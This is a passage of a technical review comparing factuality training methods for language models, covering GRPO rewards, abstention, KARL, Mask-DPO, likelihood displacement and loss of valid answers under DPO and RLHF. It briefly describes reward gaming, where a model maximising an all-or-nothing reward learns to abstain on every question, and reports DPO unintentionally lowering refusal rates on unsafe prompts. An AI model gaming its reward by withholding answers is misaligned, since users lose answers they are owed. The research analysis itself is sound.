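On biographies, DPO produced nearly the same gain in both experiments, but the results for GRPO differed more. Removing relevance from the GRPO reward in the Meta experiment added only 1.6 points of precision, so it probably explains little of the difference. A more likely reason is that the Qwen model learned from eight times as many checked answers. The Llama model had also learned from accurate answers during SFT, which may have left less room for improvement. These explanations remain uncertain because the tests differed too.

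The base model seems to matter as well. *Only Say What You Know* used both rewards as baselines and measured VeriScore's F1, which counts detail as well as precision. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average rose from 61.5 to 68.0 with the VeriScore reward and 68.1 with the all-or-nothing reward. On Qwen3-8B, it barely changed, going from 65.6 to 65.2 and 65.8 respectively. The researchers may have tuned these baselines less carefully than their own method. A model that removes false claims without adding true ones also gains less on F1 than on precision. Still, the large improvement that Chen and colleagues found on Qwen3-8B may depend heavily on the training prompts and how long the model trains.

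The two papers report similar effects of GRPO on helpfulness when the rewards are similar. Rewarding precision alone led to a win rate of 43.5% against the original model in the Meta experiment and lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by 12.5 points in the other paper. The Meta team avoided this loss by adding a relevance reward, and the other team avoided it by removing partial credit. On Qwen3-4B, the same VeriScore reward lowered the AlpacaEval win rate by only 3.3 points. The penalty for drift was three times as large in that run, which may have limited the loss.

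The results for helpfulness are harder to reconcile. DPO lowered the win rate by 13.2 points after SFT in the Meta experiment and by only 1.7 in the other. The two win rates measure different things. The Meta team compared each model with its own starting point on factual questions, while AlpacaEval uses a fixed baseline and general prompts and corrects for length. Chen and colleagues also aimed to stop training when any general test score fell by more than 10%, which would have ruled out a severely damaged model. But they applied the rule loosely, stopping the VeriScore run at 1,000 steps, when its AlpacaEval win rate had already fallen by 23%.

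### Correct answers lost to abstention

On short questions, the all-or-nothing reward led the model to say "I don't know" much more often. Chen and colleagues tested this on PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The prompt allowed the model to abstain. Their reported rates imply these shares of all questions:

| Qwen3-8B | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
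|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before training | 20.4% | 8.4% | 71.2% |
| PopQA, all-or-nothing reward | 18.0% | 55.2% | 26.8% |
| GPQA, before training | 48.8% | 1.2% | 50.0% |
| GPQA, all-or-nothing reward | 44.2% | 27.5% | 28.3% |

On PopQA, the model gave about 18 fewer wrong answers for each correct answer it lost, compared with only about five fewer on GPQA. Some of the lost GPQA answers were probably lucky guesses, because each question has four options. If the model had been guessing at random on all the extra questions it declined, it would have lost 6.6 points of correct answers, but it lost only 4.6.

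Training did not reduce the model's ability to answer. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy went from 20.2% before training to 20.6% after it on PopQA, and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA. Users who want a guess can therefore still get one by asking for it.

How readily a model should abstain depends on the reward. Suppose an answer has a probability q of being right. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining when

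q > ( r_abstain − r_wrong ) / ( r_right − r_wrong )

| Reward for right / abstaining / wrong | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 / 0 / 0 | 0% |
| 1 / 0 / −1 | 50% |
| 1 / 0 / −9 | 90% |
| 1 / 1 / 0 | 100% |

The first row is the usual reward, given only for right answers, so guessing is always worthwhile. The last row is the all-or-nothing reward, which "I don't know" gets in full because it contradicts nothing. A model that only maximised this reward would never answer, so the penalty for drift has to keep it answering.

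### The abstention trap

TruthRL, a method from 2025, uses the reward of 1, 0 and −1 with GRPO. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *KARL* that this reward can make a model stop answering. Early in training, many groups of sampled answers contain no correct answer. If three answers in a group are wrong and one is "I don't know", only the abstention has a positive advantage, so the model learns to abstain before it learns to answer better. With 64 questions per training step, the model soon abstained on every question. All its rewards were then equal, so learning stopped.

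KARL bases the reward on whether the model can answer the question. For each question, it samples eight answers. If at least one is correct, correct answers get 1, and wrong answers and abstentions get −1. If none is correct, abstentions get 1 and wrong answers get −1. In the first stage of training, half the questions use a reward for correct answers only, so any of these questions with no correct answer among the eight has no effect on training. In the second stage, all questions use KARL's reward.

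The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a set of short factual questions. The results on new questions from the same set were as follows:

| Method | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| DPO with abstention pairs | 28.7% | 30.7% | 40.6% |
| GRPO, 1 / 0 / 0 | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| GRPO, 1 / 0 / −1 | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
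| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

KARL gave more correct answers than the untrained model and far fewer wrong ones. Its second stage cut wrong answers from 31.4% of the questions to 16.7%, but it also cut correct answers from 50.6% to 42.7%. These figures don't support Gao and colleagues' description of the stage as turning errors into abstentions "without sacrificing accuracy". Compared with the model that never abstained, KARL lost one correct answer for every two errors it avoided. On TriviaQA, which has easier questions, its correct answers fell from 71.6% before training to 67.9%.

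The DPO model was trained to prefer "I don't know" to wrong answers and right answers to "I don't know", but it gave fewer correct answers and more wrong ones than KARL. On the science test ARC-Challenge, its wrong answers rose from 18.0% to 39.9%. This is only weak evidence against using DPO to teach abstention, because its pairs were based on how consistent the model's answers were across samples collected beforehand, while GRPO used a judge that compared each new answer with the known correct one.

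The number of answers KARL samples per question affects which questions count as answerable. If the model gets a question right one time in five, all four samples will be wrong 41% of the time, and KARL will then reward abstention. With eight samples, this happens 17% of the time. Sampling four answers instead of eight lowered KARL's correct answers from 42.7% to 32.2%, while sampling 16 instead of eight made little difference.

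The training questions also have to include some that the model can't answer. When Gao and colleagues used only questions that the original model got right about 90% of the time, the trained model abstained on 0.5% of test questions and answered 51.0% wrongly. Training only on hard questions worked about as well as training on the ordinary mixture. When the whole first stage rewarded only right answers, the model stopped abstaining and never started again, because online training can't reward an abstention the model no longer produces.

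Rewarding abstention can also encourage ambiguous replies. Gao and colleagues found that this happened when a language model alone decided whether an answer was correct, wrong or an abstention. A reply that named an answer but also expressed doubt could count as correct if the answer was right and as an abstention if it was wrong. They therefore used a fixed list of phrases to identify abstentions first, and the language model judged only the remaining answers.

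### Adjusting the reward to the question or the user

Other work also makes abstention depend on how likely the model is to succeed. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains models that use web search. It estimates the probability p that the model will answer each question correctly and sets the reward for abstaining to 1 − p, which makes an attempt worthwhile when p is above one half. It also lowers the reward when the model refuses too often. *TIAR* (2026) also adapts to the difficulty of the question, so developers don't have to set a risk level by hand. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a fixed reward for abstaining instead and finds that a moderate one reduces wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

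A user might accept a guess about a film but not about a drug dose. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) trained a single model to follow a confidence target p written in the prompt. The basic reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −p/(1 − p) for a wrong answer. At a target of 0.9, the penalty is 9, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right exceeds 90%.

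An earlier attempt to train a model with this reward had failed, and He and colleagues trace the failure largely to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. In the earlier group of three wrong answers and one abstention, the abstention's advantage after division is 1.73 and each wrong answer's is −0.58, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 1 or 9. The penalty's size affects the advantages only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

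He and colleagues removed the division. This made the updates at high targets very large, so they gradually scaled down both the reward and the penalty at those targets during training. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, their model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of 90%.

These averages over eight tests suggest that the stricter target removed many correct answers along with the errors. If the averages held on every test, correct answers would fall from 55% to 41% of all questions and wrong ones from 26% to 10%. The model would lose nearly one correct answer for each error it avoided. The real loss is probably smaller, because a model tends to abstain most on the tests where it is least accurate.

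When a question needs a long answer, a model that declines it entirely also withholds the parts it knows. In *Only Say What You Know*, methods that train a model to abstain lowered the average F1 of Qwen3-8B from 65.6 to 30.2. The paper's own method instead trained the model to mark each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to base its final answer on the reliable steps. VeriScore supplied the labels, and GPT-5 rewrote the example answers to leave out or tone down doubtful content. This raised the average F1 to 69.1, compared with 65.2 and 65.8 for GRPO with the two rewards tested.

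## What DPO does to a correct answer marked as rejected

A model can lose correct answers through DPO as well as through abstention. DPO applies one label to a whole answer, so it penalizes the true sentences in a rejected biography along with the errors. Sometimes it makes even the chosen answer less likely.

### The same weight on every word

Each training step moves the model's parameters against the gradient of the loss. For one preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues give this gradient as

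∇L = −β · w · [ ∇log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_l|x) ]

The weight w is the same shrinking factor σ(−βm) as in the F-DPO experiments. Inside the brackets, the y_w term raises the probability of the chosen answer and the y_l term lowers the probability of the rejected answer.

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), each given the tokens before it. DPO therefore gives every token in the rejected answer the same weight βw, whether the token belongs to a true statement or a false one.

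Suppose a rejected biography of Yo-Yo Ma contains nine true sentences and one false sentence, which gives his birth year as 1951. DPO pushes down all ten. The force on each token also depends on its current probability p, because the push on the token's score (the number that the model converts into a probability) is proportional to 1 − p. With some invented probabilities:

| Word in the rejected biography | True? | Probability | Relative push down |
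|---|---|---|---|
| cellist | Yes | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Juilliard | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1951 | No | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The model already assigns a probability near 1 to Ma being a "cellist", so DPO hardly changes that word's probability. "Juilliard" is also true, but the model gives it only a moderate probability, so DPO pushes it down more than two thirds as strongly as the false year.

Wording shared with the chosen answer cancels some of the downward push on the rejected one. If both biographies open with the same two sentences, those sentences contribute identical terms with opposite signs, which cancel completely. A shared sentence that comes after the first difference follows different text in each biography, so its two terms cancel only partly. A true sentence that appears only in the rejected biography gets the full downward push.

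Other pairs can make up for this. If the Juilliard sentence appears in more chosen biographies than rejected ones, training will probably make it more likely. But if it appears mainly in long biographies, which tend to contain more errors, it will appear more often in rejected biographies and lose probability even though it is true. Likewise, a false sentence that often appears in otherwise accurate biographies gains probability.

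### Mask-DPO: a label for each sentence

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, labelled sentences instead of whole answers so that training would not make correct sentences less likely or false ones more likely. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 32 answers to each training question. ANAH-v2, a model trained to find hallucinations, checked each sentence against a reference document and classed it as containing no facts, correct, contradicted or unverifiable. The researchers counted the first two classes as error-free and the other two as hallucinated. For each question, they paired the answers with the highest and lowest shares of error-free sentences.

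The loss then leaves out the sentences that ordinary DPO would push the wrong way. For each sentence s, let d(s) be the log-ratio

d(s) = log[ π_θ(s | x, earlier sentences) / π_ref(s | x, earlier sentences) ]

Mask-DPO adds up d(s) over the error-free sentences of the chosen answer to get M_w, and over the hallucinated sentences of the rejected answer to get M_l. It minimises

L = −log σ( β·M_w − β·M_l )

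In the example above, training now pushes down the probability of only the sentence with the false birth year. The model still reads the other nine sentences as context, but their own probabilities are no longer part of the loss.

### How much the mask helped

Gu and colleagues trained on 8,046 questions and tested on 177 questions about other topics. They also trained the same model with Tian and colleagues' method, ordinary DPO with FActScore labels. The results for the trained models are averages of five runs.

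| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Sentences without / with errors | Share without errors (ANAH-v2) | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 461 / 476 | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| DPO, FActScore labels | 657 / 499 | 56.8% | 22.7% |
| DPO, ANAH-v2 labels | 447 / 206 | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 548 / 161 | 77.5% | 25.6% |

The last two rows use the same labeller and differ in whether the loss is masked. Masking added 9.1 points as measured by ANAH-v2, which had also labelled the training data, and 2.1 points as measured by FActScore. On each measure, that is about a third of the total gain over the untrained model.

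The evidence that masking preserves true statements is weaker. The answers contained 447 error-free sentences after ordinary DPO and 548 after Mask-DPO, but this count includes sentences that contain no facts. FActScore, which counts claims, gave 5.7 correct claims per answer after ordinary DPO and 5.9 after Mask-DPO. Some of the additional sentences may therefore contain no facts.

One of the paper's sample answers loses correct details despite the mask. Asked what a hei-tiki is, the original model described a Māori pendant carved from greenstone and traditionally worn by women, as the reference document does. In its list of key facts, the Mask-DPO model didn't mention greenstone or women, and called the pendant "an important part of Māori cultural heritage".

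The same loss was larger on biographies, which were absent from the training data. FActScore rose from 30.3% to 39.4%, and false claims fell from 31.6 to 15.2 per biography, but correct claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. The model trained with FActScore labels and no mask scored slightly lower, at 38.0%, but kept 15.9 correct claims. Gu and colleagues don't report biography results for ordinary DPO with ANAH-v2 labels, so the mask's own effect there is unknown. A mask can stop DPO from directly lowering the probability of a true sentence, but the model can still learn to leave things out.

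### More topics or more questions per topic?

The Stanford experiment did not show whether adding biographies of new people would help more than adding biographies of the same people. Gu and colleagues tested a similar choice by cutting either topics or questions per topic from their full training set, which has three questions on each of 2,682 topics.

| Topics × questions per topic | Total questions | Share of sentences without errors |
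|---|---|---|
| 894 × 3 | 2,682 | 65.0% |
| 2,682 × 1 | 2,682 | 69.0% |
| 1,788 × 3 | 5,364 | 71.6% |
| 2,682 × 2 | 5,364 | 73.0% |
| 2,682 × 3 | 8,046 | 77.5% |

Spreading 2,682 questions over three times as many topics gained four points. Spreading 5,364 questions over more topics gained 1.5 points, but the difference in the number of topics was smaller. A developer with a fixed labelling budget should therefore probably cover more topics first.

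Accuracy was still rising at the full dataset size, unlike in the FLAME experiment, where more pairs built from the same answers changed almost nothing. But each run made three passes over its data, so runs on larger sets also trained for more steps. Only ANAH-v2 graded these runs.

The choice of training topics also mattered. Gu and colleagues split them into the half nearest to the test topics and the half furthest away, measuring distance by the model's own internal representations. Training on the near half gave 73.4%, compared with 68.9% for the far half. When they measured distance by other models' representations, the difference was less than a point. They conclude that the model stores topics in its own graph, and that correcting one topic also corrects its neighbours.

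To support this, they sampled up to 256 answers to each test question and kept the most accurate. The best of 256 scored 81.0% before training and 94.1% after. Gu and colleagues take the persistent gap as a sign that training changed the model's knowledge and not just its choice among answers. But a model that makes fewer risky claims would also score higher on its best answer, so the test doesn't separate better knowledge from greater caution.

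### What sentence labels cost

ANAH-v2 had to label about 257,000 answers (8,046 × 32), or roughly 1.4 million sentences at the original model's average of 5.3 sentences per test answer. An automatic labeller can do this, but it needs a reference document for every question. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, which introduced F-DPO, lists the need for fine-grained labels as a drawback of Mask-DPO and instead uses one factuality label per answer.

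The loss needs sentence labels only for the two answers in each pair, or about 85,000 sentences. If each sentence made one claim, having a doctor check them at the earlier figure of $13 per claim would cost $1.1 million. But developers who rank answers with FActScore or VeriScore already have a verdict on every claim, which they normally discard after averaging. Using these verdicts as labels would require matching each claim to the words that express it, but no further fact-checking.

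### When a sentence label is wrong

Gu and colleagues didn't test Mask-DPO with deliberately wrong labels, but the loss shows what a wrong label would do.

| Sentence | Ordinary DPO | Mask-DPO, correct label | Mask-DPO, wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, in the chosen answer | Push up | Push up | No push |
| False, in the chosen answer | Push up | No push | Push up |
| True, in the rejected answer | Push down | No push | Push down |
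| False, in the rejected answer | Push down | Push down | No push |

For a given pair, a wrong label makes Mask-DPO either ignore a useful sentence or push a sentence's probability in the wrong direction, as ordinary DPO would. The wrong push can be larger than in ordinary DPO because fewer sentences contribute to the margin, so w shrinks more slowly and training changes the probabilities of the remaining sentences more. A labeller that regularly classes obscure true facts as unverifiable would concentrate the penalty on them. Wrong labels can also cause the two answers to be ranked in the wrong order.

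Sentence-level labels are also too coarse when a sentence mixes truth and error. "Ma was born in Paris in 1951" counts as hallucinated, so Mask-DPO lowers the probability of the correct "Paris" along with the wrong year. Gu and colleagues expect labels for single clauses or phrases to work better, but they had no labeller that could supply them.

The closest evidence on label quality comes from the two runs without a mask. Replacing FActScore labels with ANAH-v2 labels raised the share of error-free sentences by 11.6 points, more than the mask did. The model trained on ANAH-v2 labels scored slightly higher even on FActScore. The choice of labeller may therefore matter at least as much as the mask.

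### When the chosen answer also loses probability

DPO can lower the probability of the chosen answer as long as the rejected answer's probability falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. It is harmless if the probability moves to an equally good answer, such as a paraphrase, but the probability can also move to an answer with the opposite meaning.

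The Princeton researchers produced this effect with a single prompt and one-word answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement in the prompt. The table gives the largest falls during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred word | Opposing words that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" to "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | "Yes" |
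| Gemma-2B | "No" to "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" to "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

This happens because of how a language model scores words. It represents the text so far as one vector and each possible next word as another, and a word's score is the dot product of the two. Training on a pair moves the text's vector in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's vector.

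Suppose, for simplicity, that each vector is a single number measuring agreement, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +2. Preferring "No" to "Never" moves the text's number by −2 − (−3) = +1. The score of "Never" falls by 3, that of "No" falls by 2 and that of "Yes" rises by 2. "No" has gained on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" has gained on both. (Real training also changes the words' own vectors, which this example ignores.)

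For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES. Let H_w be the sum of the model's internal vectors over the tokens of the chosen answer, and H_l the same sum for the rejected answer. Then

CHES = H_w · H_l − ‖H_w‖²

A higher score predicts a larger fall in the chosen answer's probability. The researchers trained three models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. On UltraFeedback, the sets ranked in exactly the same order by score and by size of fall, and the chosen answers in the lowest-scoring sets became more likely.

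The score also tends to be higher when the rejected answer is longer than the chosen one, which matters for accuracy training because the more accurate of two answers is often the shorter. The 10% limit on length differences in the Meta and University of Washington experiments may therefore have reduced displacement as well as discouraging short answers, though neither team tested this.

### Training a model to refuse made it refuse less

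Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement does practical harm. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct write two answers to each unsafe prompt in a set, and marked refusals as preferred over other answers. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, so DPO had to train the model against one of them. The refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama.

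They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, after adjusting for length, which prevented the fall and raised the refusal rate. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but the refusal rate dropped again when they kept more. Pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer tended to have lower scores than pairs with two refusals or two compliant answers, so the filter mostly kept pairs whose answers clearly differed.

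Two biographies of the same person resemble two refusals in some ways, since they share a topic, a style and most of their facts. But Razin and colleagues didn't test factual questions, and nobody knows how often probability would move from a true birth year to a false one that appears in neither biography. Discarding at least 85% of the data would also be expensive when each pair needs fact-checking.

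### Probability gathers on the likeliest output

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a "squeezing effect" that explains where the lost probability tends to go. Pushing down an unlikely word raises the scores of all other words in proportion to their current probabilities. The most likely word gains the most probability, and the others can lose some even though training didn't push them down directly.

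Suppose the rejected biography names Lyon as Ma's birthplace, at a point where its text already differs from the chosen one. One training step of size 1, applied directly to the scores, gives:

| Birthplace | Before | After pushing down "Lyon" |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing (false) | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Paris (true) | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Lyon (false, rejected) | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The step removed one false answer, but it made another more likely and cut the true answer's probability by more than a quarter. If "Paris" had been the most likely word, the same step would have raised its probability.

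Ren and Sutherland checked this on small models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 pairs from each of two general preference datasets. During DPO, the chosen answers, the rejected answers and paraphrases of both became less likely. The likelihood of paraphrases of the chosen answers fell faster than that of the chosen answers themselves. The average log-probability of the model's most likely next words rose from −113 to −63 over eight training passes.

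*Rethinking DPO* (2025) adds that the logarithm gives the rejected answer more influence on the loss. Lowering a probability from 0.10 to 0.01 changes its logarithm by 2.3, while raising it by the same amount, to 0.19, changes it by 0.64. Lowering the rejected answer's probability is therefore an easier way to widen the margin than raising the preferred answer's.

### Remedies and their evidence

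The simplest remedy adds a term that rewards the chosen answer's probability directly:

L_total = L_DPO − α · log π_θ(y_w|x)

*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that, on school mathematics problems, the log-probability of the chosen answers fell under ordinary DPO but not when this term was added. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, a similar term also prevented refusals from falling, though filtering raised the refusal rate more.

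*Smaug* (2024) introduced DPO-Positive, which penalises the model when the chosen answer becomes less likely than under the reference model. On factual answers, this also preserves the chosen answer's errors. When Gu and colleagues tried DPO-Positive on their task, the resulting answers contained 593 error-free sentences, compared with 446 for ordinary DPO, but also 291 sentences with errors, compared with 206. The share without errors was 67.1%, slightly below ordinary DPO's 68.4%.

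The evidence for dropping near-identical pairs is mixed. *Smaug* found that chosen answers lost probability especially in datasets where the two answers differed by only a few edits. Razin and colleagues found that CHES predicted displacement on UltraFeedback, but the number of edits didn't. Pairs that differ only in one date can also help factual training, because the shared opening cancels and the date stands out. The F-DPO dataset includes correct answers paired with copies containing planted errors, and training on it reduced hallucinations in most models. Removing every similar pair could therefore discard some of the most useful ones.

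Training on the model's own samples has the best support on a factual task. With Mask-DPO, Llama reached 77.5% when trained on pairs of its own answers and 59.4% on pairs from another model, InternLM2-7B. When Llama wrote the chosen answers with the reference document in its prompt, it reached only 39.4%, worse than before training. This repeats the FLAME result on a newer model, even though the mask had removed the sentences labelled false. According to Ren and Sutherland's analysis, own samples may help partly because they are rarely very unlikely, so lowering their probability causes less squeezing. But own samples aren't enough by themselves, since the refusals in Razin and colleagues' experiment were also the model's own.

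Ren and Sutherland propose running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, which raises the probability of the rejected ones. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers were preferred to the baseline's 69% of the time when ChatGPT judged and 60% when Claude did. Tian and colleagues had also run SFT on all their sampled answers, both good and bad, which may have improved their factuality results.

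Newer remedies change the optimiser or the loss. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes squeezing to the way DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers, and reduces it with an optimiser that avoids sharply curved regions of the loss. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) leaves the most common tokens out of the DPO score and reports gains on general alignment tests.

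### Does one reward per answer cause the same problem?

Online reinforcement learning with one reward per answer has the same credit problem. Suppose GRPO samples four biographies with precision of 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 0.9. The last one has an advantage of −0.075, so training lowers the probability of its nine true sentences along with the false one. The all-or-nothing reward makes this worse by giving that biography the same reward as one that is entirely false.

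Fresh samples help correct such mistakes. If a true sentence becomes rarer but the answers that still contain it score above average, later training steps will make it more common again. DPO can't do this with a fixed set of pairs.

GRPO can still make correct answers less likely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) finds that their probability often rises only slightly or falls during training. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes a more severe case in models that use search tools, where the probability of correct responses in one run dropped sharply after step 120 and training became unstable. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the squeezing analysis to GRPO and proposes a score for spotting harmful tokens before each update.

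Recent work on factual tasks uses finer-grained rewards. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) has the model list its claims with a confidence value for each. It bases the GRPO reward on whether each claim is correct and applies it only to the words of the claims, so this stage doesn't disturb the confidence values. A small fixed penalty per claim discourages padding. *FARCA* (2026) scores the individual facts in a model's reasoning against evidence and weights each score by its reliability, which should limit the damage from doubtful labels. *Beyond Saying Less* (2026) argues for finer-grained rewards in models that describe images, where the hallucination is often a small part of an otherwise accurate description.

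## How many valid answers survive DPO and RLHF

Many factual questions have more than one right answer. For example, a model asked to name a country that borders Switzerland can correctly answer Italy, Austria, France, Germany or Liechtenstein. But a preference pair needs a rejected answer, so a labeller who compares "Italy" with "Austria" must mark a true answer as the worse one. If enough labellers prefer the same answer, training can make the other one rare.

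### A 60–40 preference between two correct answers

Suppose Italy and Austria start out equally likely and raters pick Italy 60% of the time, perhaps because it comes to mind first. In the Bradley-Terry model this is a reward gap of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The optimum that DPO and RLHF share multiplies the odds of Italy to Austria by e^(0.405/β), which is the same as

(0.6/0.4)^(1/β)

For comparison, suppose the false answer "Spain" is equally likely at the start, and raters prefer Italy to it 95% of the time.

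| β | Odds of Italy to Austria | Odds of Italy to Spain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 to 1 | 361 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 58 to 1 | 6 trillion to 1 |

At β = 0.5 the model almost never names Spain and still names Austria fairly often. At β = 0.1 it names Austria about once for every 58 times it names Italy, although no rater thought Austria was wrong. Lowering β to suppress false answers therefore also magnifies the raters' mild preference for Italy over Austria. Noisy labels make developers more tempted to lower β. If careless raters prefer Italy to Spain only 77% of the time, the model at β = 0.5 names Spain about once for every 11 times it names Italy.

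Developers often use a small β. Ivison and colleagues used 0.05 for PPO, and at that value the optimum would favour Italy by more than 3,000 to 1. Real training stops well before the optimum, so the actual loss of valid answers should be smaller.

This can happen even if the raters don't favour Italy. If ten indifferent raters each pick one of the two countries at random, they split five to five only about a quarter of the time. With one label per pair, as in most datasets, an even split is impossible.

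If a fact-checker instead gives both countries the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same at the optimum for any value of β, and both become more likely relative to Spain. The damage in the first case therefore comes from the forced choice between two correct answers, and in theory it is the same for DPO and RLHF. In practice, DPO also directly lowers the probability of the rejected answer's words, so "Austria" can lose probability to answers outside the pair too.

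### Preference collapse

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme form of this loss "preference collapse". It starts with a model trained only to maximise reward. If 51% of labellers prefer one answer and 49% the other, the first has a slightly higher reward, so the model that maximises reward gives the first answer every time.

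The KL penalty prevents this, but it also preserves the reference model's own leanings. At β = 1, the optimum multiplies the reference model's odds by the raters' odds. With the same 60–40 preference for Italy, its share of the two answers changes as follows:

| Italy's share in the reference model | Italy's share at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 10% | 14% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 93% |
| 99% | 99.3% |

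The result matches the raters' preference only if the reference model starts at 50%. Xiao and colleagues regard any mismatch as a bias because they want a model to give each answer as often as people prefer it. That is reasonable for their example of suggesting coffee or tea, but it is a poor target for facts. If raters wrongly prefer Spain to Italy 5% of the time, a model that matched them would name Spain once for every 19 times it named Italy. A developer would want the model to keep a correct answer like Austria and lose a wrong one like Spain, regardless of how many raters chose each.

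The researchers tested the theory with PPO on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, using a public dataset of about 112,000 human preferences. They sampled two answers to each prompt and compared their probabilities. The reference model usually gave one of the two nearly all the probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

They suspect that differences in length explain much of this, because each additional token makes a text less probable. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a 50-token answer is about 70,000 times as likely as a 100-token one. This ratio is a poor measure of whether valid alternatives survive. A model can name Austria in a short sentence or a long paragraph, and the chance that it names Austria at all is the sum of the probabilities of every text that does so. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reference models assign much higher probabilities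 to some texts than to others, but weak evidence that RLHF removes correct content.

Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a term that rewards spreading probability over many answers. Used alone, this term would also encourage meaningless text, so they apply it only to answers to which the reference model assigns enough probability and keep the usual penalty for the rest. The mismatch with the reward model's preferences, which would be zero for a perfect match, fell from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B. But the outputs in these comparisons also became less varied, as measured by entropy, which fell from 1.05 to 0.79 on Llama and from 1.85 to 1.71 on OPT. They didn't test a version for DPO.

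### Less variety after training

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023), the standard reference on this subject, reports that RLHF models performed better than SFT models on unfamiliar inputs but produced less varied outputs. In their slides, Kirk and Mediratta distinguish variety among several answers to one prompt from variety across different prompts. Only the first is directly relevant to whether a model keeps several valid answers. They also measure wording, content and logical disagreement separately, which is useful because the three can change in different directions.

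*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) extended this work to DPO and two related methods, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of from pairs, and ORPO adds a preference term to SFT and needs no reference model. The researchers took a version of LLaMA-7B with SFT, trained it on a mixture of general and safety preferences, and sampled 16 answers to each test prompt. In the table, content variety is how far apart the answers are in meaning, according to a model that turns sentences into vectors. Wording variety is how many different short word sequences the answers contain.

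| Test prompts | Content variety: SFT / DPO / PPO | Wording variety: SFT / DPO / PPO |
|---|---|---|
| General instructions, as in training | 0.258 / 0.246 / 0.264 | 0.680 / 0.702 / 0.696 |
| AlpacaEval | 0.288 / 0.261 / 0.302 | 0.764 / 0.782 / 0.769 |
| Harder, multi-step instructions | 0.211 / 0.188 / 0.209 | 0.786 / 0.791 / 0.788 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 0.370 / 0.362 / 0.340 | 0.848 / 0.850 / 0.828 |

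After DPO, the answers on all four sets used more varied words but were 2% to 11% closer in meaning. A combined score would hide the drop in variety of meaning. On the first set, the paper's overall diversity score rose slightly, from 0.469 to 0.474, because the gain in varied wording was larger.

The results for PPO are less clear. Janiak and colleagues conclude that every method except ORPO reduced variety, but in their figures PPO's content variety is slightly above SFT's on two of the four sets. KTO lost the most variety, with an average of 0.240 against 0.282 for SFT.

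The difference in β alone could explain why DPO lost more valid answers than PPO, so the result doesn't show that DPO is worse at preserving them. The researchers used a β of 0.1 for DPO and 0.4 for PPO. With a 60–40 preference for Italy, the optimum that both methods share would favour Italy by 58 to 1 at a β of 0.1 and by 2.8 to 1 at 0.4.

Some of the lost variety may also have been false. If a model stops wrongly naming Spain alongside Italy and Austria, its answers become less varied but no valid answer is lost. DPO reduced content variety most on the harder instructions, where the share of answers that a judging model rated factually worse than a reference answer also fell, from 24.2% to 15.0%. PPO barely changed either measure. The test prompts were general instructions without a list of acceptable answers, so nobody can tell from these scores how many correct answers disappeared.

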